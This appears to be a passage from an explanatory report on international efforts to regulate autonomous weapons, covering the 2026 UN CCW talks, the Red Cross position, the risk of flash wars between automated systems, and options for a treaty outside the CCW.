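This is positive only if the secret lasts at least 34 encounters. Inspectors who usually find a violation sooner would remove the incentive, even if they often missed it at first. However, a country might save its fast setting for a single decisive battle, and discovery would then come too late to matter.

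### The UN talks in 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules before the treaty's review conference in November, but not on whether they would be binding. By September, American and Russian opposition had raised doubts about the outcome of the talks (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026).

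Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting formal negotiations but did not succeed. The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition.

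Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The experts can now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down".

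The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. These rules would protect civilians and soldiers but may not do much about flash wars, which could begin between systems that attack only drones, missiles or radars. To prevent them, governments would also have to limit how such systems respond to each other, for example by requiring human approval before they fire across a border.

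CCW decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them. Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Because 163 states favour negotiations, this might produce stronger rules sooner. But the treaty would not slow the forces of the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, if they stayed out. In that case, even a narrow agreement between rivals would do more to prevent a flash war between them.
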